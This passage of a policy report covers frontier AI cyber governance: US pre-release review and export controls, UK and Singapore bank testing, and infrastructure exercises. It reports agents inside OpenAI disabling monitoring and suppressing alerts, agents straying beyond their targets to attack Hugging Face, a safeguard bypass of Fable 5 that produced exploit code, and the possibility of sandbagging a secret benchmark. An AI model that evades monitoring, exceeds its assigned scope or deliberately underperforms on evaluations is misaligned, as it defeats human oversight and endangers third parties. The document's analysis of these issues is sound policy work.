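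OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The cases at AISI and Anthropic give this some support, as does Bonta's own description of the attack as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). But no other published case involved hundreds of agents attacking one company for days, and a danger can be common in an industry without any one company having handled it well.

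The lawsuit could also make companies less willing to report incidents. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A developer's lawyers might now advise it to publish less or to keep outside investigators away. Silence might have protected Anthropic, whose January incident came to light only because the company went looking for it, but it would not have protected OpenAI in July, because Hugging Face had already found the intrusion. A legal duty to report serious incidents would remove much of the advantage of silence, particularly if courts and regulators treated prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

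## The US framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking ability

The US government has a process for reviewing models that are very good at hacking before their developers release them. President Trump set it up in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, and described it as voluntary. Within four weeks, however, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and White House offices had persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the government was licensing frontier models without admitting it. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but planned to show them only to the companies taking part.

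### The steps in Section 3

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the process. Its other sections deal with related matters, such as a clearinghouse for software flaws and the prosecution of people who use AI for hacking or fraud. Section 3 works as follows:

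1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is above the threshold.
4. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
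5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model could give dangerous help with biology and still not be covered. The NSA does not have to announce which models are above the threshold. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, but outsiders could not tell from this whether the NSA had designated the model.

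Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a critical legal analysis, points out that the 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, and that the public may have to wait much longer. Some news reports described it as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access lasts, so a developer and the government could in principle restrict a model to these partners indefinitely.

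The 30-day limit on the government's access was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The limit is close to the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and far longer than the week or so AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered one week would still comply with the order.

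Trump's order leaves open what officials may do with a model during that time. They would presumably test it and use it to find flaws in government systems. The NSA could also have reasons to use it against foreign systems. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 3 provides for limits on use and protection of trade secrets, but leaves the details to the framework. The Congressional Research Service also warns that holding sensitive information about many models in one place could attract attackers.

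The clause on licensing only prevents officials from citing Section 3 as authority for a licensing system. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not rely on the order to sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

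The Commerce Department used one of those other powers ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

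The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing to see the government's rules. The government had never before used this export control power to restrict access to an AI model.

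In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

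Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it made the right comparison, because the danger of a bypass depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have.

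Anthropic also said it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got requests within that margin past the classifiers, but had not obtained anything the safeguards were meant to prevent.

One defence of the government's decision is that officials could not be sure a small bypass would not lead to a larger one. Anthropic said the model was available to hundreds of millions of people, and a suspension, unlike a major attack, was reversible. Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, and that the same standard would therefore stop almost all new releases. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide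 range of harmful behaviour.

Part of the difficulty was that the industry had no common scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could discover it

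Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. With a common scale, officials and companies could argue about specific scores, but they would still have to agree on who assigns them.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Protect Democracy notes that the names of these organizations and the criteria for choosing them are not public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

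By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, it weakens the case for withdrawing the models.

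Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside official testers, supply computing power for government research, and warn quickly of serious ways around those safeguards. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Some of these promises continued work already under way. But Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse them, because it negotiated while its two most advanced models were under government restrictions.

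### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While the controls were still in force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June.

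Accounts differ on how much say the government had over who took part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also says that customers needed government clearance, and attributes this to OpenAI. If approval was required, the government could veto customers rather than just be told who they were.

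OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it, saying that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, below its Critical level for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

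CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI, a civilian centre, therefore had a visible role in both cases, although the order gives the NSA the lead. The NSA's benchmark was not due until August, and the agency's role in the June decisions is not public.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were. Altman thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

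A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### Whether this is licensing

A licence is a permission that a company must have before it may do something. By that definition, the two cases differ.

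| Question | Section 3 as written | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer have to wait for the government? | No | Yes, under export controls | No known order, but OpenAI agreed to wait |
| Was there a public standard to meet? | No | No | No |
| What could follow a refusal? | No stated penalty | Legal penalties | No stated penalty |
| How did the restriction end? | Does not apply | Commerce withdrew the controls | OpenAI launched after tests and talks |

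Anthropic needed a licence to export the models for 18 days. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he wrote that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The requirement came from export law, so officials could maintain that they had kept to the wording of Section 3, but this made little difference to Anthropic because its products were offline.

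GPT-5.6 is the harder case because OpenAI agreed to a request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. In his view, the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them, without explicit authority from Congress. He sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer and thinks OpenAI understood them that way.

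Conner also worries about favouritism. In one hypothetical case, a president secretly holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. In another, he makes one political party's national committee a trusted partner and excludes the other's. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to temporarily restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant that power by law, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

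The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published a similar criticism on the day the preview began. *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement involuntary licensing and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, very probably wrote the essay. Willison (2026) quotes an essay with the same date and a similar title under Ball's name. Ball's past work for Trump makes it hard to dismiss the criticism as partisan, but he has since taken a job at OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, and now has an interest in the outcome.

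Ball is particularly concerned about the cost of delay. A developer earns most from a frontier model in the few months before competitors match it. If that period lasted four months and competitors kept to their own schedules, a 30-day delay would take up a quarter of it, and the 90 days in the May draft would have taken up three-quarters. The loss would be smaller if the review took place while the company was preparing its launch, or if its competitors also had to wait.

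The administration argues that the order rules out mandatory licensing and that all testing and meetings are voluntary. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that the government should be a partner to innovators and not stifle them. Some facts support this account. No known order required OpenAI to limit its launch, and the preview lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI also called its cooperation the best way to reach a wide release soon.

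But a request is less voluntary if refusing it may lead to an order. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If those requests came before 12 June, OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a request and then receive an order.

A rough calculation shows how such a threat works. GPT-5.6 was in limited preview for 13 days, and Fable 5 was offline for 19. Suppose that a day of either costs a company the same amount, and that a refusal leads to a 19-day shutdown with probability *p*. The company saves money by complying if

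19*p* > 13, so *p* > 0.68

But a shutdown is probably worse than a delay, because it cuts off customers who already depend on the model. If a shutdown costs twice as much per day, complying is cheaper whenever *p* is above 0.34. A company could therefore comply even if it thought the government would probably do nothing.

The events of June therefore support a narrower claim than Conner's. The government had shown that it could and would stop a release, which made its next request hard to refuse. It did not yet have an ordinary licensing system, with known conditions and a regular way to apply. This may be worse for developers than ordinary licensing, because they cannot plan for conditions they have not seen.

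Classifying the threshold could also lead developers to join without any threat, because a company can learn whether its model is above it only by asking the government, as hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Companies may also join because the government helps choose which organisations get early access. The same newsletter considers the possibility that developers will instead ignore the framework and make it irrelevant. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

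Just Security suggests that the largest companies may welcome the arrangement. Under the order, the agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and no other outside group, so established companies can influence rules that smaller competitors will later face. This claim doesn't fit the June cases very well, since both Anthropic and OpenAI lost sales and objected publicly. It is more plausible for the framework itself, which both companies wanted and could discuss with officials.

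### The security case for a secret benchmark

Neither the order nor the fact sheet explains why the benchmark should be classified, but there are good reasons to keep at least part of it secret. Realistic hacking tests may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or methods the NSA learned from watching foreign states, and publishing these would help attackers. Publishing the threshold could also reveal which defences the NSA thinks would withstand an attack.

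Secrecy also makes a test harder to manipulate. A model that scores below the threshold avoids the review, so the greater worry is that developers will lower their scores rather than inflate them. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them while leaving its other hacking skills intact.

These arguments are much weaker for the testing conditions. Without revealing any attack, the NSA could publish the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, and its token budgets, which strongly affect hacking scores. AISI gave such details for Zero Energy.

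The order also allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The agencies could use this provision to let a few outside specialists with security clearance examine the benchmark. The public would still not see the tests, but someone other than the NSA would have checked whether they measure what they should.

There is no comparable case for hiding the whole framework. An official acknowledged in August that it is not classified, but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. Some parts might still deserve protection, such as how a company secures its unreleased models, but officials could remove those and publish the rest.

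### What outsiders cannot check

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) called the document a draft but was unsure whether it was final. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision not to publish it "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

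The order does not require the framework to be published, and the White House planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework from four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued them. It wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the criteria for granting access and the legal authority for the programme, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold.

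Without this information, a company that is not a trusted partner cannot find out why it isn't one or what its competitors are getting. Businesses cannot tell whether their software suppliers have early access to a model that could find flaws in their products. Members of Congress cannot judge whether the voluntary process works well enough or needs to be backed by legislation. Allied governments do not know whether they can become trusted partners.

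Protect Democracy points out that safety researchers working on remedies after the Hugging Face intrusion cannot tell whether the government tests for this kind of failure, or whether its requirements conflict with the remedies they propose. Section 3 concerns a model's hacking ability. A review could measure that ability accurately and still miss a model's tendency to attack systems it was not told to attack.

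The complaint is one side's argument in a lawsuit, but these points follow from the fact that the terms are unpublished. Protect Democracy goes further and calls the framework a secret regulatory regime, which it cannot show without having seen the document. If the terms let a developer refuse a review or leave halfway through without penalty, the administration could answer the charge by publishing them.

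### The framework since August

The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 13 October, six weeks after Protect Democracy sued. It is unclear whether the government has since released it or how the court has ruled.

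It is also unclear whether the AI task force Trump announced in October has changed the framework, or how the framework relates to the accord AI companies signed with the White House in September. The original framework has not been published, so outsiders would have nothing to compare a revised version with.

One question Conner leaves open is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. At least one developer still shares them, as OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in November before releasing it. But that doesn't show whether OpenAI needed American permission, or whether the US government had the model first.

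It is also unclear which models the framework covers. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says it applies to models whose developers do not release their code, but Section 3 contains no such limit. Axios reported, without giving details, that officials and companies discussed open-source models at the August meeting. There is no clear evidence that the government has since extended the framework to them.

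A review before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers it could control, but no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The trusted-partner stage would also work only while the weights stayed private. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to give the NSA a month's access to a model before anyone else can use it.

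## Financial regulators and banks in Britain and Singapore

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, financial regulators in Britain and Singapore worked with banks on withstanding attacks from AI models that can hack and on using such models for defence. The British work builds on CBEST, a scheme in which private testers attack a financial firm's live systems under regulators' supervision. CAISI and AISI, by contrast, measure what the models can do.

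### How a CBEST test works

The Bank of England has run CBEST since 2014, together with the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. CBEST covers important financial firms and market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses. Regulators usually request a test as part of routine supervision. They can also request one after an incident, and a firm can ask for one itself, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

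The firm hires two accredited companies, one to study its likely attackers and one to carry out the attack. A small control group of senior staff manages the test, and nobody else in the firm is supposed to know about it. This secrecy lets the testers see whether the firm's security staff notice an intrusion and how they respond.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides a test into four phases:

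1. Initiation, about 6 weeks. The regulator names the important services to test, and the firm identifies the systems behind them. They agree on what the attackers should try to achieve, such as reading secret data or making a system unavailable.
2. Threat intelligence, about 10 weeks. The first company works out who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it beforehand. It writes fictional scenarios based on real attacks, and the regulator comments on them.
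3. Penetration testing, about 14 weeks. The second company acts out the scenarios on the live systems and usually reports its progress every week. If it gets stuck, the firm may help it reach the next stage so that it has time to test the later defences.
4. Closure, about 4 weeks. The firm writes a plan to repair the weaknesses, and the regulator reviews it. The regulator then follows the repairs for six to 12 months, or longer.

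These phases add up to 34 weeks, but the average test takes 9 to 12 months.

Attacking a working bank is risky, so the control group can halt the test at any time. Testers may reach a position from which they could do serious damage, but they stop there. They also need explicit legal permission, because breaking into a computer without it is a crime in Britain. AI testers adopted some similar precautions after the incidents of July 2026, including named targets and live monitoring.

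The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments completed by regulators and counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic: missing software updates, badly stored passwords, staff with more access than they needed, poor monitoring, and helpdesks that did not properly check who was calling. An AI model used for hacking could exploit the same weaknesses, so CBEST's findings remain useful even though its testers are people.

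CBEST is slow compared with progress in AI. At the rate AISI estimated in February, models' cyber capabilities would grow about four- to sixfold during a single test, so the scenario could understate the threat by the time the firm had fixed any weaknesses. The Bank is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing capabilities, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

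### Similar tests in the European Union and elsewhere

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo a test of this kind on live systems at least every three years, although an authority can change the interval. In Britain, regulators decide when to call for a CBEST test. The methods are similar enough that *Beyond the checklist*, a sales page from the security company CovertSwarm, presents this type of testing as a way to meet both British and EU expectations.

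The EU has a common framework for the tests, TIBER-EU, and countries such as Germany and Belgium have their own versions. CREST's *What is cyber threat intelligence and how is it used?* (2024) also lists schemes in Singapore, Hong Kong, Australia and Saudi Arabia. Smaller British firms can use STAR-FS, which the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) describes as an adaptation of CBEST for firms whose failure would not threaten the whole financial system.

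### The British response to Mythos

On 22 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) met to discuss Mythos. The Bank of England convenes this group, in which financial firms and authorities prepare for disruption. Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that CMORG concluded the industry was "prepared" for frontier AI.

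British banks still had no access to Mythos, the model that prompted the meeting, at the end of May, so that conclusion can't have come from them trying it on their own systems. CMS reported that Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations, mostly American, after the White House asked it not to distribute the model more widely. The banks may still have had good reasons for confidence in their existing defences.

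The joint statement that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued on 15 May was less reassuring. It warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become more exposed as models improved. The FCA and the other two authorities wanted firms to act in five areas:

- governance: boards should understand the risk, pay for protection against it and consider insurance
- software flaws: firms should find and repair more of them, faster, without causing new disruption
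- suppliers: firms should know which outside services and open-source software they rely on
- protection: firms should limit what an attacker can reach, and consider automated defences that work as fast as an AI attacker
- recovery: firms should be able to restore services quickly

The statement added no rules, but Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes it as "a clear supervisory signal" about how firms should interpret the existing ones. A bank that ignored the statement and then suffered a serious attack would probably face questions about each of the five areas.

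By September, some British financial firms were using frontier models to look for flaws in their own systems. The regulators' publications that month do not name the models or explain how the firms got access, so it is unclear whether any of the firms used Mythos. The publications also do not mention regulators supervising that access. They describe only controls that the firms apply themselves, such as keeping the model in an isolated environment and requiring a person to approve risky actions.

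### The Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum

The Bank of England launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum in July so that firms could tell each other and the authorities what they had learned from using frontier AI for cyber defence. Its members are systemically important banks and market infrastructures from groups with headquarters in the UK. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part, according to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026). Business Quarter describes the members as institutions with access to advanced models, but the Bank does not list access as a condition of membership.

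The headquarters condition seems to exclude the London arms of American banks, some of which may have had earlier access to the best models. AI developers are not on the Bank's list either. The Bank's page does not name the member firms or say what they may repeat outside the meetings. It says only that the Bank will publish the main themes and that these publications will not set new expectations.

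On 2 September the Bank published an article on the forum's discussions of the "harness", meaning the tools, data, controls and working procedures around a model. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) reports that members had found access to a powerful model was not enough for reliable cyber defence. A harness can, for example, give separate AI agents different kinds of flaw to look for and have them check each other's findings before a person sees them. No single product had proved complete, and some firms were considering software that coordinates several tools, partly to avoid depending on one supplier.

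Firms also had to decide how much information to give the model. It finds more useful flaws if it can read a bank's source code and security plans, but anyone who took over the model or its harness could then use that information against the bank. Some firms were therefore considering denying the model access to their most sensitive code and business areas.

*Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review the FCA published the same day, draws on the regulator's discussions with firms and is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized ones. Its main finding is that models discover flaws faster than firms can repair them. Experts sometimes reject a substantial proportion of the flaws a model reports, but the real ones can put considerable pressure on the people who repair them.

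A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a model reports 1,000 possible flaws a month and experts reject 80% of them. At half an hour each, checking them all takes 500 hours, or about three specialists working full time. If engineers can safely repair 120 of the 200 genuine flaws, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows by 80 a month and reaches 480 after half a year. A better harness could filter out the false findings and save the specialists time, but the backlog would grow just as fast.

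The bank is still better off knowing about the flaws, because they were there before the model found them. But deciding which to repair first has become harder. Firms told the FCA that models can combine several minor flaws into a serious route of attack, so repairing the flaws with the worst individual ratings may leave such a route open. Some firms now give more weight to how much disruption an attack along a given route would cause.

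Neither publication says how many firms contributed, how many flaws they found or how long repairs took. The findings are plausible, and the two regulators agree on the main points, but some of the same firms may have spoken to both. Other banks can use the publications to see what problems to expect, but not to judge whether they repair flaws more slowly than their peers.

### Singapore's taskforce

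Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Singapore's Parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did, according to *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026). The government was learning about the model from partners who had access. By then the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, had met the chief executives of major financial institutions to discuss AI-enabled attacks.

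Tan described Mythos as part of a continuum and said AI was amplifying an existing systemic risk. He said nobody had yet seen AI agents carry out a whole attack campaign on their own, but it was a matter of time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face just over two months later. On the day Tan spoke, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, urging them to review whether their defences were still adequate. It wanted boards to lead the review because they can direct more money and staff to security.

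On 28 July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce, whose members had been working together since May. MAS and ABS (2026) list the members as themselves, the three big local banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB), the Singapore Exchange, the payments company NETS and Banking Computer Services, which helps run the country's payment systems. The taskforce has three jobs:

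- helping financial firms share their experience of using AI for security
- running small trials of AI defence tools and improving firms' knowledge of cyber defence
- writing guidance on how to detect, prevent and respond to AI-enabled attacks

The announcement did not name the tools or models in the trials, and it gave no timetable or results. A useful trial could plant known flaws in a copy of a bank's system, then measure how many the tool finds, how long engineers take to repair them and how many false alarms the tool raises. Repair time matters most if Singapore's banks find repairs as difficult as British banks do.

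Singapore gave all three jobs to one taskforce, while British authorities spread similar work among CMORG, the forum and the regulators. A single taskforce can quickly turn lessons from a trial into guidance, but the regulator hears about banks' difficulties while helping to write advice that banks will later have to consider.

### Testing a bank and testing a model

These arrangements examine different things from AISI's tests of models.

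| Activity | What it examines | Who learns the details |
|---|---|---|
| CBEST | One firm's live defences and its staff's response | The firm, its testers and its regulators |
| UK information-sharing forum | Firms' experience of using AI for defence | Members and the authorities that attend |
| Singapore taskforce's trials | AI tools for defence | Not public |
| UK stress test planned for 2027 | How firms restore services in an AI-related disruption | Not yet clear |
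| AISI's cyber ranges | A model's ability to attack | AISI, with the main results public |

When a bank uses a model to search its own systems, the result is weak evidence of what the model can do, because it also depends on the harness and the state of the bank's software. The model may find little because the bank is secure or because the harness is poor. To compare models fairly, several banks would have to run them on the same system with the same tools and token budget.

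AISI can make that kind of comparison, but its ranges lack the security teams that a large bank employs. CBEST tests include those teams, who respond to the attack without knowing it is a test. An obvious next step would be to let a frontier model play the attacker in a CBEST test. This would show whether a model can beat a well-defended company, which AISI's evaluations have not shown either way.

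It would also be dangerous. CBEST normally requires testing on live systems. According to the forum's article, people generally regard putting frontier models directly into live networks as higher risk, especially without cyber safeguards. An agent that strayed outside its limits by mistake could reach a supplier or a payment system that other banks use. One compromise would be to have the model search a copy of the network for routes of attack, which accredited human testers would then try on the real one. It is unclear whether the Bank's update of CBEST will allow this.

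For now, the Bank of England is concentrating on how firms and authorities would cope with an attack. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability because of advances in AI agents and open-weight models. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

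The 2027 stress test will include a frontier AI scenario. In October CMORG rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider, and the authorities planned a December exercise on how they would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents. These exercises can show whether firms and officials can work together under pressure, but not whether a given model could cause the disruption, because the organisers decide that in advance.

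### Whether banks will speak candidly

A bank that admits a weakness to its supervisor may have to spend money repairing it, and may face closer supervision or a penalty. If other banks are present, competitors also learn about the weakness and the details are more likely to leak. The bank that speaks takes these risks, but the other banks get most of the benefit.

*Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, the law firm TLT's commentary on the September publications, gives banks another reason for caution. Nikesh Shah, a compliance manager at TLT, says that regulators are building "a detailed picture of good and poor practice" and that supervisory expectations may later harden. He concludes that firms should engage now, but a bank could also decide to tell the forum about its successes and withhold its failures.

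The protections the Bank has described are modest. Its article attributes nothing to any firm and says its themes are not new supervisory expectations. The Bank does not promise, in the article or on the forum's page, that supervisors will not act on what they hear. It has been more open about the AI Consortium, a separate body where it discusses AI with industry. The consortium has published terms of reference. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) state that members' views are not those of their institutions, which lets people speak without committing their employers. That would help less in the forum, where the sensitive information is about the employer's systems.

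A promise of complete immunity would be hard to justify. The FCA's general principles already require firms to be open with it and to disclose anything it would reasonably expect to be told. If a bank could avoid the consequences of a serious flaw by mentioning it in the forum, its customers would be less well protected. It might be enough for supervisors to agree not to penalise a firm for describing a failed trial or a flaw it was already repairing.

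CBEST depends much less on candour, because independent testers produce the evidence and the firm must hand over their draft and final reports if the regulator asks. The Bank of England says testers must also tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of excluding its weakest systems, warning its security staff or pressing for a good result. However, the test officially has no pass or fail, the firm removes technical details such as system names from its reports before the regulator sees them, and the public summaries name nobody.

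The 2025 results give some reason to prefer this kind of evidence. Firms' own scores for how well they gathered and used information about threats exceeded the targets in every area, yet testers found that some firms could not detect an attack in its early stages. This shows that a firm can rate itself highly on threat intelligence and still have serious gaps elsewhere. It doesn't prove that firms exaggerated, because the scores and the attacks measured different skills and an outside company had reviewed the scores.

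The regulators' September publications suggest that firms have been fairly frank about general problems. Firms told the FCA that frontier AI was exposing weaknesses in how they controlled access and repaired flaws, and the FCA concluded that organisational readiness was the main challenge. This message is more sober than CMORG's in April. But neither publication describes a specific failure, and outsiders cannot tell whether firms withheld such cases or the regulators left them out.

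The NCSC could help, because it attends the forum but does not supervise banks. Firms could give it the details of a failure, and it could pass on only the lessons that apply to others. It also works closely with AISI, so it could tell the institute when several banks had seen a model behave unexpectedly.

In Singapore, MAS supervises the banks and belongs to the taskforce, and the July announcement mentioned no protection for firms that report failures. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS issued guidelines in October that make financial institutions accountable for the AI in their services, even when another company supplies it. The guidelines give banks a strong reason to check outside tools carefully, but they may also make a bank reluctant to tell MAS about a fault in a tool it already uses.

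## Exercises with water, energy and other infrastructure operators

Water and power companies have more reason than banks to keep even hired security testers away from their live systems, because a mistake could injure people. Simulated plants and discussion exercises are safer ways to test. In 2025, a US national laboratory used Anthropic's Claude to attack a simulated water treatment plant. In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their computers, rehearsed AI incidents with developers and operators. CISA is separate from CAISI, the AI testing centre.

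### Why live tests are dangerous

Industrial plants run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that open valves, start pumps and switch circuits. Failures in these systems can hurt people, whereas staff can usually restart a crashed office computer without harming anyone. For example, if the controller that adds chlorine to drinking water crashes or acts on a false reading, unsafe water may reach homes before anyone notices.

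Much of this equipment is old, and operators may keep a controller for decades. The designers of many older controllers assumed that only trusted staff would reach them. Such a controller may carry out any command it receives, and it may freeze when a tester scans the network for devices. If testers find a weakness, the manufacturer may no longer offer a repair.

Operators also cannot easily shut down a plant for a test, because towns need water around the clock. In a CBEST test, a bank's control group can halt the attack at any time, but halting an attack on a plant would not stop a chemical or electrical process that it had already disturbed. Using an AI model as the attacker would add to the risk, since AI agents being tested in July 2026 went beyond their assigned targets.

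Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to attack a Mexican water and drainage utility. The intruder got into the utility's office network and then tried to reach its control systems.

### The simulated water treatment plant

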